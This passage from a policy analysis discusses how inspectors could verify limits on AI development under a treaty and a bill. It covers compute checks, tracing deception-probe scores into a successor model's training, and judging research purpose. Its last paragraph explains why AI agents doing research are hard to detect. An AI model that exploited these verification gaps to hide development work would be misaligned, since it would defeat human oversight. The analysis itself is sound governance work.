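| Destination of the results | The successor's training code, data and rewards | Moderate for files and scores, hard for ideas |
| Purpose | Interviews, project proposals, messages | Hard |

Compute is easy to check under the treaty because the runs it bans occupy many chips for a long time. Scher thinks inspectors could find large data centres, but is less sure about small ones. But the Sanders bill's threshold applies to the original model, so an inspector has to know which model the company fine-tuned, and can't learn that from any of the power measurements. For a suite of dictionaries, the inspector also needs the company's records.

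Purpose seems to be the hardest to verify. Under the terms that Zvi quotes, Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An evaluator can establish a fingerprint or a line of code independently, but it usually has to rely on the person who started a project to learn why they started it. Judging purpose also gives officials a lot of discretion. Brivael Le Pogam, an AI entrepreneur quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), complains that Amodei's plan has nothing to constrain the regulators. That complaint is stronger against a rule that has officials judge motives than against one that has them check files.

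How easily an inspector can trace where the results went depends on whether they are data or ideas. If a probe's scores are used to filter the successor's training data or as rewards in its training, the successor's code and data records should contain them. The inspector can start from the successor and work backwards, which is manageable because a company trains few frontier models. If the result is an idea, there may be no file to find, and the inspector would have to rely on interviews, much as when judging the work's purpose.

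AI agents make this problem harder because they have no employment records, and on a chip their research looks like any other inference. Scher warns that once AI systems do most of the research, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone is running a model to work on AI development, which he expects to be much harder than keeping track of people. But agents may also make inspection easier, because their work can leave a written record of each instruction, file and result, which few human researchers keep. If the company preserves and shares those records, the evaluators could trace a deception probe from the first prompt to the last use of its scores.
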